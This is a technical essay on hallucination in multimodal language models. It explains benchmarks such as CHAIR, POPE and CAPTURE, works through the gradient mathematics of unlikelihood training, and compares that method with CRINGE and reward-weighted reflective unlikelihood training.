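# Unlikelihood training against hallucination in multimodal models, compared with preference-based fine-tuning

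## How multimodal models learn to answer, and how hallucination is measured

A multimodal model is a language model that also takes images as input and answers in text. Such models caption photographs, read charts and answer questions about pictures, but they also hallucinate, which means they make statements that the image does not support. Two families of training methods aim to reduce hallucination. Unlikelihood training directly lowers the probability of unwanted words. Preference-based fine-tuning, which includes reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) and direct preference optimisation (DPO), uses pairs of answers in which one is better than the other. Both usually start from a model that has already learned to answer by imitation, and both change the probabilities it gives to words.

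In an invented example, a photograph shows a woman on a beach, sitting in a chair under a blue umbrella, with a surfboard beside the chair and a small boat offshore. There are no birds. A user asks for a description, and the model writes, "A woman sits in a chair under an umbrella, with a surfboard beside her and several birds at the water's edge."

### From image to words

*Evaluating Object Hallucination in Large Vision-Language Models* (Li, Du and colleagues, 2023) lists the usual parts of a large vision-language model: a vision encoder, a language model, and a network that aligns the two. LLaVA, an open model family popular in hallucination research, is a simple example. *Aligning Large Multimodal Models with Factually Augmented RLHF* (Sun, Shen and colleagues, 2023) uses a version in which the image encoder, CLIP, turns the picture into a grid of feature vectors. A linear layer then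 maps those vectors into the word-embedding space of the language model, Vicuna, so that it can process them alongside text. *MM-Snowball* (Jiang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) writes the resulting input as a single sequence: the visual tokens, then any earlier dialogue, then the current question.

The model writes its answer one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of a word. At each step it computes a raw score, the logit z, for every token in its vocabulary. The softmax function turns these scores into probabilities:

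p(w) = exp(z(w)) / Σ exp(z(u)), where the sum runs over every token u in the vocabulary.

Suppose the beach description has reached "and several", and the vocabulary has only three words: "birds" with a logit of 3, "waves" with 2 and "people" with 1. The exponentials are 20.1, 7.4 and 2.7, which gives probabilities of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The software picks either the most probable token or a random draw, appends it to the text and repeats the step. The likelihood of a whole answer is the product of its token probabilities, so the log-likelihood is the sum of the logarithms of those probabilities.

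Since the probabilities must add up to one, changing one token's probability also changes others. If the logit of "birds" drops from 3 to 1 and the other logits stay the same, the probability of "birds" falls to 0.21 and that of the correct "waves" rises to 0.58. But the probability of "people", which is just as false, also rises, from 0.09 to 0.21.

Much of the evidence suggests that hallucinations come from language habits. Li and colleagues found that about half of the objects that models hallucinated in an image were among the ten most frequent in COCO, a large collection of labelled everyday photographs that much of the training data draws on. Shen, Wu and Rajan (2026), in *Reducing Object Hallucination in LVLMs via Emphasizing Image-Negative Tokens*, compared each token's probability given the clean image with its probability given a heavily blurred, noisy copy. In descriptions by LLaVA-1.5-7B,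 around 95% of hallucinations occurred within three tokens of a token whose probability hardly changed. Most tokens' probabilities hardly changed, so this figure is less striking than it looks, but it is consistent with a model that often continues a sentence from its earlier words rather than from the image.

### Learning from example answers

The encoder and the language model first train separately, on images and on text. A second stage aligns them on pairs of images and captions. The third stage is supervised fine-tuning: developers collect images, questions and example answers, and adjust the model to raise the likelihood of those answers. For an example answer of T tokens the loss is

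L = −(1/T) Σ log p(y(t) | y(1), …, y(t−1), image, question).

At every position the earlier tokens come from the example, whatever the model itself would have written there.

One step of gradient descent on this loss raises the logit of the example token in proportion to 1 − p and lowers every other token's logit in proportion to that token's own probability. So if the example has "several waves", the logit of "birds" falls, but only because it is a different word, and the logit of a harmless alternative such as "ripples" falls in the same way. In the toy case the loss at this position is −log 0.24, or about 1.4 (using natural logarithms), whether the remaining probability is on a falsehood or a good synonym. The model's own sentence about birds is not in the training data, so nothing marks it as wrong. A penalty on wrong tokens, or a comparison between two answers, is meant to supply that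 information.

In a small experiment, Sun and colleagues used a reward model, a network that scores answers, to discard 30%, 50% or 70% of LLaVA's training data, then fine-tuned on the rest. Results on three benchmarks, including two hallucination tests, barely changed. They suspected this was because the training lacked negative feedback, but said the reward model may also have been too weak to pick out the bad examples. The experiment cannot separate the two explanations. Imitation can still help, since adding human-annotated question-and-answer and caption data improved the same researchers' scores on the POPE object test from 76.0 to 82.7 without any negative signal.

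Imitating example answers can also teach a model to guess, because whoever writes the answers cannot tell what the model can make out in the picture. If an answer names a detail too fine for the encoder to capture, the model is trained to state something it cannot see. LLaVA's early data came from a text-only version of GPT-4, which worked from captions and object locations without the image, and some of its answers did not match the pictures.

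### Objects, attributes and relations

Jiang and colleagues break the content of an image into three types of fact: that an object exists, that it has some attribute, and that it stands in some relation to another object. Hallucinations fall into the same three types. The birds are an object hallucination. A "red umbrella" would be an attribute hallucination, since the umbrella is blue, and a surfboard "under the chair" would be a relation hallucination. Leaving out the boat is an omission rather than a hallucination, and is often acceptable in a short caption.

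Hallucinations also differ by cause. *HallusionBench* (Guan, Liu and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes language hallucination, in which the model reaches a conclusion without using the image, from visual illusion, in which it misreads the image. *When Prompts Override Vision* (Khayatan, Parekh and colleagues, 2026) tried to separate the causes with questions about COCO photographs. LLaVA-1.5-7B's object recognition was mostly adequate. It correctly recognised 95% of the objects that were present and correctly denied 91% of randomly chosen absent ones. But it was right only 55% of the time about absent objects that would have suited the scene. When the question presupposed such an object, as in "What colour are the birds?", the model rejected the false premise in 6% of cases.

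### Counting false objects with CHAIR

Rohrbach, Hendricks and colleagues (2018), in *Object Hallucination in Image Captioning*, devised the CHAIR metric because the usual caption scores could reward invention. In one of their examples a caption with a non-existent bench scored 0.87 on CIDEr, a standard measure of similarity to human captions, while a correct caption of the same photograph scored 0.54. CHAIR has two versions, and lower is better for both:

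- CHAIRi = hallucinated objects / all objects mentioned
- CHAIRs = captions with at least one hallucinated object / all captions

Rohrbach and colleagues determined which objects are in an image by combining COCO's object labels with the objects people mention in their captions of it. The beach photograph contains five objects from COCO's list: person, chair, umbrella, surfboard and boat. Here is the model's caption beside a much shorter one.

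| Caption | Objects mentioned | Hallucinated | CHAIRi | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The full caption with "several birds" | 5 | 1 | 1/5 = 0.20 | 4/5 = 0.80 |
| "A woman sits on a beach." | 1 | 0 | 0/1 = 0 | 1/5 = 0.20 |

CHAIRs over these two captions is 1/2. The short caption has a perfect CHAIR score but gives very little information, so the last column shows recall, the share of the reference objects that appear in the caption. *The Devil is in the EOS* (2025) pairs recall with CHAIRi.

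The effect is large. Shen and colleagues compared ordinary fine-tuning of PaliGemma-3b, a small multimodal model, with an existing method that trains a model to stop earlier. CHAIRs fell from 51.0% to 15.8%, but recall also fell, from 76.3% to 56.1%, and the average answer shrank from about 101 to 42 by their length count. Some of the gain was real, since the share of false objects among those mentioned also fell, from 15.3% to 6.5%. Still, they left the method out of their ranking because the difference in length made the comparison unfair. The wording of the request also matters. When Li and colleagues asked LLaVA for "a short caption", CHAIRs was 32.7%, and when they asked for "a brief description", it was 62.7%.

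CHAIR also covers only 80 types of object and their synonyms. It would miss an invented lighthouse on the beach, or an umbrella wrongly described as red. *Image Captioning Evaluation in the Age of Multimodal LLMs* (2025) describes a successor, ALOHa, which uses a language model to extract the objects from the caption. ALOHa therefore doesn't need a fixed list, but it still checks only objects.

### Asking questions instead

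Li and colleagues proposed POPE, a measure that does not depend on caption length. It consists of yes/no questions such as "Is there a bird in the image?", half of them about objects that are present. The absent objects are chosen in one of three ways: at random, from the most frequent objects in the dataset, or from the objects that most often accompany those in the picture. The last method produces the adversarial set, which might include a question about a bird in a picture of a beach. The original LLaVA answered "yes" to 95% of the questions in the random set, so its accuracy was 54%, only slightly better than the 50% expected from guessing. POPE does not measure what a model writes unprompted. A model may answer "no" when asked about birds and still mention them when it describes the image, and Sun and colleagues reported disagreements of this kind.

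Their own benchmark, MMHal-Bench, therefore uses open-ended questions. It has 96, covering eight types, including attributes, counting, spatial relations and objects that do not exist. GPT-4 rates each answer without seeing the image, by comparing it with a human-written answer and a list of what the image contains. People also checked the answers of two models, and GPT-4's judgments of whether an answer contained a hallucination matched theirs in 94% of cases. The benchmark is small, and Sun and colleagues chose its questions so that one particular LLaVA model would fail. They also warn that short or evasive answers can score well, a problem similar to the one with CHAIR.

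HallusionBench has 346 images and 1,129 yes/no questions. Its images include charts, maps, tables and optical illusions as well as ordinary scenes, so it tests reasoning about images at least as much as honest description. Its best feature is the use of controls. Guan and colleagues edited 181 of the images so that the right answer to a question often changes; the beach equivalent would be to paint in some birds and ask again whether there are any. They report three accuracies:

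- the share of all questions that the model gets right;
- the share of images for which it gets every question right;
- the share of questions that it gets right for every version of the image.

A model that answers from habit gives the same reply to both versions and fails the third measure. In 2023, GPT-4V scored 31% on this measure, and no other model tested reached 16%.

### CAPTURE and detailed captions

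For long descriptions, Dong, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Benchmarking and Improving Detail Image Caption*, built DetailCaps, a set of 4,870 images with reference captions by GPT-4V and Gemini 1.5 Pro, and a score named CAPTURE to go with it. A parser extracts the objects, attributes and relations from the model's caption and from the references. The software then matches the two sets, first by identical words, then by synonyms, then by similarity of meaning. Precision is the share of the caption's elements that find a match in the references, and recall is the share of the references' elements that the caption covers. F1, their harmonic mean, goes into a weighted average:

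CAPTURE = (5 × F1 for objects + 5 × F1 for attributes + 2 × F1 for relations) / 12.

CAPTURE rewards completeness, which CHAIR does not, but a higher CAPTURE score need not mean fewer hallucinations. Dong and colleagues retrained LLaVA-1.5-7B four times on detailed captions it had generated. Its CAPTURE score rose from 51.3 to 54.4 because recall rose from 43.8 to 49.5, while precision fell from 64.6 to 61.7. Precision is itself only a rough guide to hallucination, since a true detail that the references omit also lowers precision.

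The metric agrees moderately with human judges. Dong and colleagues found a correlation of 0.47 with human scores on 100 images, the highest of the conventional metrics they tried, and *Painting with Words* (2025) found 0.35 on a different set of captions. *CapProbe* (2026) dismisses the approach as shallow keyword matching, which seems a little harsh because the metric matches by meaning.

These limits matter because *Perception in Reflection* (Wei, Zhao and colleagues, 2025), which applied unlikelihood training to multimodal models, relies on MMHal-Bench, HallusionBench and DetailCaps for much of its evidence. It reports a precision of 67.3 and a recall of 42.2 on DetailCaps for its baseline, LLaVA-1.5-7B before unlikelihood training. Dong and colleagues had measured 64.6 and 43.8 for the same model on the same images. A difference of two or three points between papers may therefore reflect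 only a difference in set-up.

### How far newer models still hallucinate

LLaVA-1.5 dates from 2023, and it is fair to ask whether the problem has outlived it. It has. Zhou, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Unified Hallucination Fuzzing for Multimodal Large Language Models*, measured the share of questions on which models hallucinated under ordinary testing:

| Model | Existence of objects | Attributes | Relations |
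|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 14.5% | 23.3% | 28.5% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 22.0% | 26.0% | 37.0% |
| LLaVA-1.6-13B | 22.5% | 47.3% | 35.5% |

LLaVA, the older open model, is far behind Gemini on attributes and about level with it on the other two. Zhou and colleagues caution that this measure penalizes long answers, which Gemini tends to give, so the near-tie probably makes LLaVA look better than it is. The task is harder still with several images at once. In *Fine-Grained Multi Image Object Hallucination Benchmark* (2026), 29 models averaged 36.1% accuracy, and the best, Gemini 2.5 Pro, reached 64.4%.

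The gap between older and newer models is widest when the text is misleading. On Khayatan and colleagues' false-premise questions, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a newer model about the size of LLaVA-1.5, rejected the premise 65% of the time, compared with 6% for LLaVA-1.5. Jiang and colleagues tested models in six-turn dialogues in which the user introduces a falsehood at the third turn and builds on it. At the first turn, LLaVA-1.5-7B was right 61% of the time and GPT-5 68%. By the fifth turn, LLaVA-1.5 had dropped to 0.5% and GPT-5 to 49%.

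## The unlikelihood loss

Supervised fine-tuning shows a model what to write but not what to avoid. *Neural Text Generation with Unlikelihood Training* (Welleck, Kulikov and colleagues, 2019) added a penalty on unwanted tokens to reduce repetition rather than hallucination. Language models of the time often repeated themselves. When the paper's baseline model always picked the most probable token, 44% of the four-word sequences in its text were duplicates, compared with 0.6% in human text. *Negative Training for Neural Dialogue Response Generation* (He and Glass, 2019) had already tried a related approach on chatbots that gave malicious or overused replies.

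### A penalty added to the ordinary loss

For an unwanted token with probability p, the unlikelihood loss is −log(1 − p). Since 1 − p is the probability that the model writes something else, the loss is close to zero when the token is rare and grows without limit as p approaches 1. At each position t the developers choose a set C(t) of unwanted tokens, and training minimises

L(t) = −log p(y(t)) − α Σ log(1 − p(c)), where the sum runs over every token c in C(t).

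The first term is the ordinary likelihood loss for the example token y(t). The constant α sets the weight of the penalty, and when α = 0 the loss is the same as in supervised fine-tuning.

In the beach example, with "birds" at 0.67, "waves" at 0.24 and "people" at 0.09, the likelihood term for "waves" is 1.4. Marking "birds" as unwanted adds −log(1 − 0.67), or about 1.1, so the total loss now also depends on how much probability the model gives to a known falsehood. A person or another program has to identify that falsehood and put "birds" in C(t), because the formula doesn't.

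Values of α vary widely. Welleck and colleagues illustrate their analysis with α = 1, while *Offline Exploration-Aware Fine-Tuning for Long-Chain Mathematical Reasoning* (Mu, Zeng and colleagues, 2026), which penalises wrong solutions to mathematics problems, suggests a value such as 0.0001. These values mean little on their own, because the strength of the penalty also depends on how many tokens it covers and how probable they are.

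### Token level and sequence level

Welleck and colleagues used the loss in two ways. In the token-level form, the model trains on human text, and at each position C(t) contains all earlier words except the correct next one. This takes little compute, but the penalised words are only guesses at what the model might wrongly repeat.

The sequence-level form uses the model's own mistakes. The model reads the first 50 tokens of a passage and generates the next 100. A program then marks every token that belongs to a repeated phrase, and the loss penalises each marked token at the position where the model wrote it. Despite its name, this form penalises individual tokens rather than the likelihood of the whole sequence. A whole-sequence version would hardly work, because an answer of 30 tokens, each with a probability of 0.8, has a likelihood of about 0.001, so −log(1 − p) would already be almost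 zero.

Both forms reduced repetition on Wikipedia articles. Perplexity is a check on general quality. It is the exponential of the average loss per token on unseen human text, and lower is better.

| Training | Repeated four-word sequences | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| Likelihood only | 44.2% | 25.6 |
| Token-level unlikelihood | 28.3% | 26.9 |
| Sequence-level unlikelihood | 13.7% | 25.4 |
| Both | 5.8% | 26.7 |

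The sequence-level stage took only 1,500 updates. Crowd workers preferred the text of the model trained with both forms to the baseline's in 41 of 50 comparisons. They preferred the text of the model trained with the token-level form alone in 17 of 30, which could easily be chance. Ordinary fine-tuning, which trains a model further to imitate text, reduced repetition in GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, only from 51% to 46%, while sequence-level unlikelihood reduced it to 4%.

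As a control, Welleck and colleagues penalised a random 10% of the tokens in the model's continuations, whether or not they were repeats. Repetition on the validation text fell from 42.9% to 25.3%, compared with 13.0% when they penalised the actual repeats. So a good part of the gain came from pushing the model away from the text it tends to generate, without any information about what was wrong with that text. This works for repetition because almost any departure from a loop is an improvement. The result is much less reassuring for hallucination, where a model pushed away from one wrong object, such as "birds", may name another, such as "people".

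### How hard the loss pushes

A training step changes the model's weights, but the weights affect the answer through the logits. The derivative of the loss with respect to a token's logit z therefore shows in which direction, and how strongly, a step tries to move that token. For the penalised token it takes two steps to work out:

- By the softmax formula, raising z changes the token's probability at the rate dp/dz = p(1 − p).
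- The loss −log(1 − p) changes with p at the rate 1/(1 − p).

The product is p. Gradient descent moves against the derivative, so the loss pushes the logit down with a strength equal to the token's current probability.

Gradient ascent is the obvious alternative. It reverses the sign of the ordinary loss, so that training minimises log p. The rate of change of log p is 1/p, and multiplying this by p(1 − p) gives 1 − p. The two methods push in the same direction but with very different strengths:

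| Probability of the unwanted token | Unlikelihood: p | Gradient ascent: 1 − p |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.99 |

Unlikelihood pushes hardest on a token that the model is about to write and eases off as the token becomes rare. Gradient ascent starts gently on a confident error and pushes harder as the error disappears. It never reaches a natural stopping point, because log p has no lower limit. (Minimising p itself would give p(1 − p), which is weak at both ends. *The Surprising Effectiveness of Negative Reinforcement in LLM Reasoning* (2025) derives this push for a wrong token in reinforcement learning.)

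The difference has practical effects in machine unlearning, where researchers have for years used gradient ascent to try to remove particular material from a trained model. *Unlearning That Lasts* (2025) argues that because the loss has no lower bound, such models write gibberish afterwards, even when training includes a second term meant to keep the text legible. In *Crossing the Margin Cliff*, Yin, Liu and colleagues (2026) report that gradient ascent ruined a model's general abilities within tens of steps.

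The push to lower a token's probability weakens as that probability falls, which may also have a drawback. Yin and colleagues argue that this weakening makes suppression stop early and leaves the material easy to recover. They tested fourteen unlearning methods, and fine-tuning on twenty of the forgotten examples restored much of the rest. I would not attribute all of this to the weakening push, since methods whose push does not weaken had the same problem.

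The push also grows with p, regardless of what the token means. Suppose the loss penalises every token of "several birds at the water's edge". The word "edge" is harmless, but it is nearly certain after "water's", so it receives a stronger push than "birds" does. For this reason, *Negative Self-Distillation* (2026) warns of damage to punctuation and other routine tokens.

### Where the freed probability goes

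Any probability that "birds" loses must go to other tokens. For another token j with probability p(j), the derivative of the loss with respect to its logit is −p(j) × p/(1 − p), so a step of gradient descent raises that logit in proportion to the probability the token already has. *Beyond the Sampled Token* (2025) finds the same pattern when reinforcement learning penalises a token, with the most probable alternative getting the largest increase.

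If a step of size 1 acts directly on the logits of the beach example, with no likelihood term, the probabilities change as follows:

| Token | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| birds (penalised) | 0.67 | 0.40 |
| waves | 0.24 | 0.47 |
| people | 0.09 | 0.13 |

If the step had lowered only the logit of "birds", the other words would have gained probability in proportion to what they already had. Because the step also raises the other logits, the most probable of those words, "waves", gains somewhat more than its proportional share. "Waves" is the correct word here only by luck. If "people" had been the second most probable word, with the logit that "waves" has, the same step would have raised its probability from 0.24 to 0.47 and replaced one hallucination with another. In a real model, the logits also depend on shared weights, so a step at this position can change the probabilities of words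 at other positions.

The likelihood term helps by supplying a correct token, but it does not fully solve the problem. With "waves" as the example and α = 1, the two terms together push "waves" up with a strength of 1.24 and "birds" down with a strength of 1.33. They also push "people" up by 0.09, whereas ordinary fine-tuning would have pushed it down by that amount. Welleck and colleagues derived the general rule that tokens other than the example and the penalised one rise when the penalised token's probability is above 1/(1 + α), which is 0.5 for α = 1, and fall when it is below.

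*Straight to the Gradient* (2021) makes the more serious claim that, above the same threshold, training lowers the probability of the correct token. It argues that optimisation should shrink the gradient, which here would require making the correct token less probable. This seems mistaken, because gradient descent follows the gradient's direction rather than minimising its size. Above the threshold, that direction raises the correct token's logit more strongly than ordinary training does.

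Mu and colleagues keep α very small because they worry about the factor p/(1 − p), which is 99 when p is 0.99 and has no upper limit. But this factor multiplies the probabilities of the other tokens, which total only 0.01, so the gradients on their logits add up to 0.99 in magnitude. For a single penalised token, no logit receives a gradient larger than 1 in magnitude, which is also the limit in ordinary training. A small α may still be wise when a batch contains thousands of tokens that the model predicts with high confidence, but the formula for a single token does not show exploding gradients.

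*A Simple Contrastive Learning Objective for Alleviating Neural Text Degeneration* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) points out that when several tokens are penalised at one position, each token's own penalty pushes its logit down, but the penalties on the other tokens push it up. If developers mark both "birds" and "people" as unwanted, the penalty on "people" pushes its logit down by 0.09, but the penalty on "birds" pushes it up by 0.18. If we ignore the likelihood term, the logit for "people" rises until "birds" has lost enough probability, even though the loss is supposed to suppress both tokens.

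### From repetition to false statements

A program can find repeated phrases by counting, but someone has to label contradictions and false claims, and it is often unclear which words in the labelled text are at fault. *Don't Say That! Making Inconsistent Dialogue Unlikely with Unlikelihood Training* (Li, Roller and colleagues, 2019) uses the simplest option, which is to penalise every token of the bad utterance. Its general formula also allows a different weight for each token, which could come from a reward score.

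The training data were pairs of dialogue sentences that people had labelled as consistent, neutral or contradictory. The model was trained with the likelihood loss on the consistent and neutral pairs and with the unlikelihood loss on the contradictory ones. Before this training, its perplexity was 12.5 on contradictions and 36.7 on neutral replies, so it gave contradictions much higher probability, probably because they tend to reuse the words of the sentence they contradict. When one neutral and one contradictory reply were compared, the model gave the neutral one the higher probability only 18% of the time.

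After unlikelihood training, the figure was 78%. The perplexity of contradictions rose to 248.9, while perplexity on ordinary dialogue rose only from 11.4 to 11.9. The gains were smaller, though still large, when the model was given a full conversation. It then preferred the neutral reply 70% of the time, up from 37%.

Two examples suggest that the model had learned to use context rather than just avoid certain words. "I love running" had a perplexity of 226.9 after a speaker said they did not like running, but only 3.1 after a speaker said they did. Hallucination training needs to teach a model to use a photograph in the same way, so that "birds" becomes improbable for a beach without birds and stays probable for one with them. Learning this distinction probably depends on having good examples that use the same words as the bad ones.

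These tests measured only the probability of sentences that the researchers supplied. *Building a Role Specified Open-Domain Dialogue System Leveraging Large-Scale Language Models* (Bae, Kwak and colleagues, 2022) measured both this probability and what the model wrote by itself. The researchers built a Korean chatbot that telephones older people who live alone. It has no body and no live information, so it must not invite anyone to its house or announce the weather. A large language model wrote thousands of sample conversations, and annotators marked the first unacceptable utterance in each. The researchers used the turns before the marked one for the likelihood loss and the marked turn for the unlikelihood loss. They discarded the later turns because the conversation might already have gone wrong.

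Unlikelihood training made known unacceptable utterances much less probable, raising their perplexity from 2.5 to 46.7, while the perplexity of acceptable ones rose from 2.1 to 2.5. It seems to have had much less effect on how often the chatbots wrote bad replies. When crowd workers talked to the chatbots, the share of replies the workers had to correct fell from 4.7% to 3.8%. That is roughly 61 errors in 1,291 replies against 57 in 1,497, a difference that could be chance. The share of replies that broke the chatbot's persona fell more clearly, from 0.76% to 0.23%, though this amounts to about ten cases against three. Most of the remaining errors were replies that made no sense in context.

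### CRINGE and the choice of an alternative

Unlikelihood training does not specify what should replace the unwanted token, so later researchers tried to choose a replacement. Jiang, Zhang and colleagues compared the logits of the unwanted tokens with that of the correct one and left all other logits alone. With GPT-2, this reduced repeated four-token sequences to 0.8%, compared with 14.4% for the better of the two unlikelihood versions they tried. But perplexity on short passages was worse, at 64 compared with about 27 for unlikelihood.

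Their method needs to know the correct token, which labelled bad answers do not provide. Adolphs, Gao and colleagues (2022), in *The CRINGE Loss*, got round this by drawing a replacement from the model's own most probable tokens, excluding the unwanted one. For an unwanted token with logit z(bad) and a replacement with logit z(alt), the loss is

log(1 + exp(z(bad) − z(alt))).

The push now depends on the gap between the two logits. If "waves" is the replacement for "birds", the loss pushes the logit of "birds" down with a strength of 0.73, pushes that of "waves" up equally, and leaves that of "people" unchanged. But the replacement is drawn at random and isn't checked against the image. With only these two alternatives, "people" would be drawn 27% of the time, and the loss would then directly raise the logit of a false word. Adolphs and colleagues acknowledge that they rely on the model being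 good enough to suggest reasonable replacements.

For the chatbots they tested, it apparently was. They trained a 400-million-parameter model to avoid toxic replies and, separately, contradictions, and used classifiers to judge the results:

| Training | Safe replies | Replies without contradictions |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 59.4% | 79.3% |
| Unlikelihood | 86.7% | 92.3% |
| CRINGE, one round | 94.5% | 95.3% |
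| CRINGE, repeated on the model's own replies | 99.9% | 96.5% |

The 99.9% is inflated because the classifier that judged safety had also labelled the replies for the repeated training. In the single round, which is a fairer comparison, CRINGE still led clearly on safety and by a smaller margin on contradictions. The two methods were almost level on general conversation with user feedback, with word overlap with human replies at 17.5 for unlikelihood and 17.8 for CRINGE.

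## Weighting the penalty by a reward score

Most image captions are partly right, but a label such as "contradictory" marks a reply as either good or bad. The beach caption invents some birds but is right about the woman, the chair, the umbrella and the surfboard. A reward score can reflect this because it rates how good an answer is with a number. In one experiment, Li and colleagues had already varied the penalty from token to token, increasing it the more the model overused a word compared with people. Wei and colleagues instead score whole captions and use the score to set how strongly training both reinforces and penalises each one. They call this reflective unlikelihood training.

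### The objective

The training data are dialogues in which a model describes an image, receives feedback and tries again. For a dialogue of T turns, training maximises

Σ [σ(t) log p(t) + α(1 − σ(t)) log(1 − p(t))], where the sum runs over the turns t = 1, …, T.

Here p(t) is the probability of the answer at turn t, given the image, the question and all earlier answers and feedback. The weight σ(t) is that answer's reward divided by the maximum reward, so it lies between 0 and 1. The constant α, which sets the overall strength of the penalty, is 10.

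The first term is the ordinary log-likelihood, and the second is the unlikelihood loss with its sign reversed, because training maximises the objective. Every answer gets both terms. For a caption that scores 5 out of 10, the likelihood has a weight of 0.5 and the penalty a weight of 5. At a score of 9 the weights are 0.9 and 1, and at 10 they are 1 and 0, so only a perfect caption has no penalty. In a typical dialogue the first answer is poor and the last is good, so the emphasis shifts from the penalty to the likelihood as the dialogue goes on.

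A reward can also weight the likelihood alone. In *Recursive Introspection*, Qu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) trained language models to correct their own answers to mathematics problems, and multiplied each answer's log-likelihood by exp(r/τ), where r is the reward and τ a constant. If τ = 1, a correct answer (r = 1) has a weight of 2.7 and a wrong one (r = 0) has a weight of 1. They then centred the rewards on the average for the same problem, because easy problems, where most answers get high rewards, would otherwise dominate training. Centring changes the balance between problems, but within each problem a correct answer still has 2.7 times the weight of a wrong one. Since an exponential is always positive, training still reinforces any wrong answer left in the data, though less than a correct one. The penalty term in reflective unlikelihood training is meant to make such answers less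 likely.

### Building the dialogues

Wei and colleagues drew 10,000 images at random from LLaVA-665K, a training dataset for the LLaVA models. For each image, LLaVA-1.5-13B wrote eight captions at temperatures from 0 to 1.4, in steps of 0.2. The temperature divides every logit before the softmax. At 0 the software always picks the most probable token, and higher temperatures make unlikely tokens more common. In the beach example, a temperature of 1.4 lowers the chance of "birds" from 0.67 to 0.58 and raises that of "people" from 0.09 to 0.14. Captions written at higher temperatures tend to be worse and often contain invented objects, which helps because the method needs bad captions as well as good ones.

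Two kinds of score then rate the captions. For the first, a strong multimodal model such as GPT-4o awards up to 10 points and gives its reasons:

- 4 points for describing nothing that is absent from the image;
- 2 for identifying objects correctly;
- 2 for detail;
- 1 for coherence;
- 1 for completeness.

Hallucination therefore directly determines less than half of the score. In one of the paper's examples, a caption of a garden statue says a monster holds two guitars and a drum, when it holds only one guitar. The caption still gets 7 out of 10, including 3 of the 4 points for avoiding hallucination. A short, accurate caption could also lose three points for missing detail.

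The second score is rule-based and works almost exactly like CAPTURE. It takes its reference captions from GPT-4o and Gemini-Pro, and it weights the F1 values for objects, attributes and relations 5:2:2 rather than CAPTURE's 5:5:2. Part of the training reward therefore closely resembles a metric that Wei and colleagues later used to test the method.

A filter keeps only images whose captions differ enough in quality. Under the model's score, the best caption must have more than 9 points and lead the worst by more than 4. Under the rules, whose scores run from 0 to 1, the best must exceed 0.55 and lead by more than 0.2. (The paper's diagram of the process shows a first caption with a score of 7, which must be only illustrative, since no caption can score more than 11.)

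The researchers then arrange one to three captions of an image from worst to best, with feedback in between. In a dialogue with several turns, the first answer is always the lowest-scoring caption and the last is always the highest-scoring. One dialogue is about a photograph of a book on Pepsi-Cola collectibles. The first caption describes bottles on display and scores 5. The feedback is that the image shows a book, followed by a request for a better caption. The second caption correctly describes a book but names only one of its two authors, and scores 9. After feedback about the missing author, the third caption names both. Dialogues built from the rule-based score contain only a general request to do better, without such explanations.

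LLaVA wrote all eight captions independently and the researchers put them in order afterwards, so the later captions were not written in reply to the feedback. Wei and colleagues describe this as similar to online training, in which a model learns from its own current output, but the captions come from a single round before training starts. Qu and colleagues came closer to online training, because their model made successive attempts at the same problem and they collected new attempts after each round of training. Wei and colleagues train both a 7B and a 13B model but describe only one dataset, so the smaller model apparently learned from the larger one's mistakes.

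Wei and colleagues report a total of 11,065 samples from 8,101 images, but their counts by dialogue length (3,649 with one turn, 2,621 with two and 3,795 with three) sum to 10,065. The difference is exactly 1,000, so one digit is probably wrong. Going by the separate counts, 6,416 dialogues begin with the worst caption. The other 3,649, or 36%, contain only the question and the best caption, so they teach good first answers directly. Any improvement in first answers may therefore come partly from imitating good captions rather than from the penalty.

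Training starts from LLaVA-1.5 after its usual instruction training and makes one pass through the dialogues, with a batch size of 8 and a learning rate of 10⁻⁶. It updates only the language model and leaves the image encoder unchanged. It therefore can't improve the encoder's representation of an image, but it can change how the language model uses that representation.

### Where reward and penalty balance

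For a single token with probability p, the objective is σ log p + α(1 − σ) log(1 − p). The first term grows with p and the second shrinks. Their sum is greatest where the derivative is zero:

σ/p − α(1 − σ)/(1 − p) = 0.

Multiplying out gives σ(1 − p) = α(1 − σ)p, and solving for p gives the balance point

p* = σ / (σ + α(1 − σ)).

Below p* the objective raises the token's probability, and above it the objective lowers it. When α = 1, the denominator is σ + 1 − σ = 1, so p* = σ. The objective is then the standard loss for a yes/no prediction with σ as the target, and a token in an answer scored 7 out of 10 would settle at a probability of 0.7. With α = 10 the balance points are much lower:

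| σ | p* with α = 1 | p* with α = 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.09 |
| 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.19 |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.47 |
| 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.66 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 |

When the filter uses the model's score to select multi-turn dialogues, it requires the first caption to score below 6 and the last above 9. This keeps their balance points well apart, with the first below 0.13 and the last above 0.47.

The strength of the push follows from the same formula. Multiplying the derivative by p(1 − p), as for the plain unlikelihood loss, gives the push on the token's logit:

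σ(1 − p) − α(1 − σ)p = (σ + α(1 − σ)) × (p* − p).

The push is proportional to the distance from the balance point. The factor multiplying that distance is larger for bad answers, rising from 1 for a perfect caption to 5.5 for one with σ = 0.5. If the beach caption scores 5, the word "birds", which has a probability of 0.67, gets a strong downward push of −3.2.

But the direction of the push depends on how probable a token is, not on whether it is true. In the same caption, "people", with a probability of 0.09, would be almost exactly at the balance point and get hardly any push. A false word with a probability of 0.02 would get a push of +0.39, so training would make it more likely. This matters because the worst of the eight captions will often come from a high temperature, which makes improbable words more common. The penalty therefore works better against false words to which the model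 habitually gives a high probability than against random ones.

The penalty can push down correct words even in good captions. A caption that scores 9 has a balance point of 0.47, and many of its tokens will be more probable than that, so the net push on them is downward. In the Pepsi example, the second caption's only stated error is the missing author, yet if "Cola" has a probability of 0.95 after "Pepsi-", the push on it is −0.9. With α = 10, a token with a probability of 0.8 gets an upward push only if its caption scores above 9.75 out of 10. With α = 1, a score above 8 is enough.

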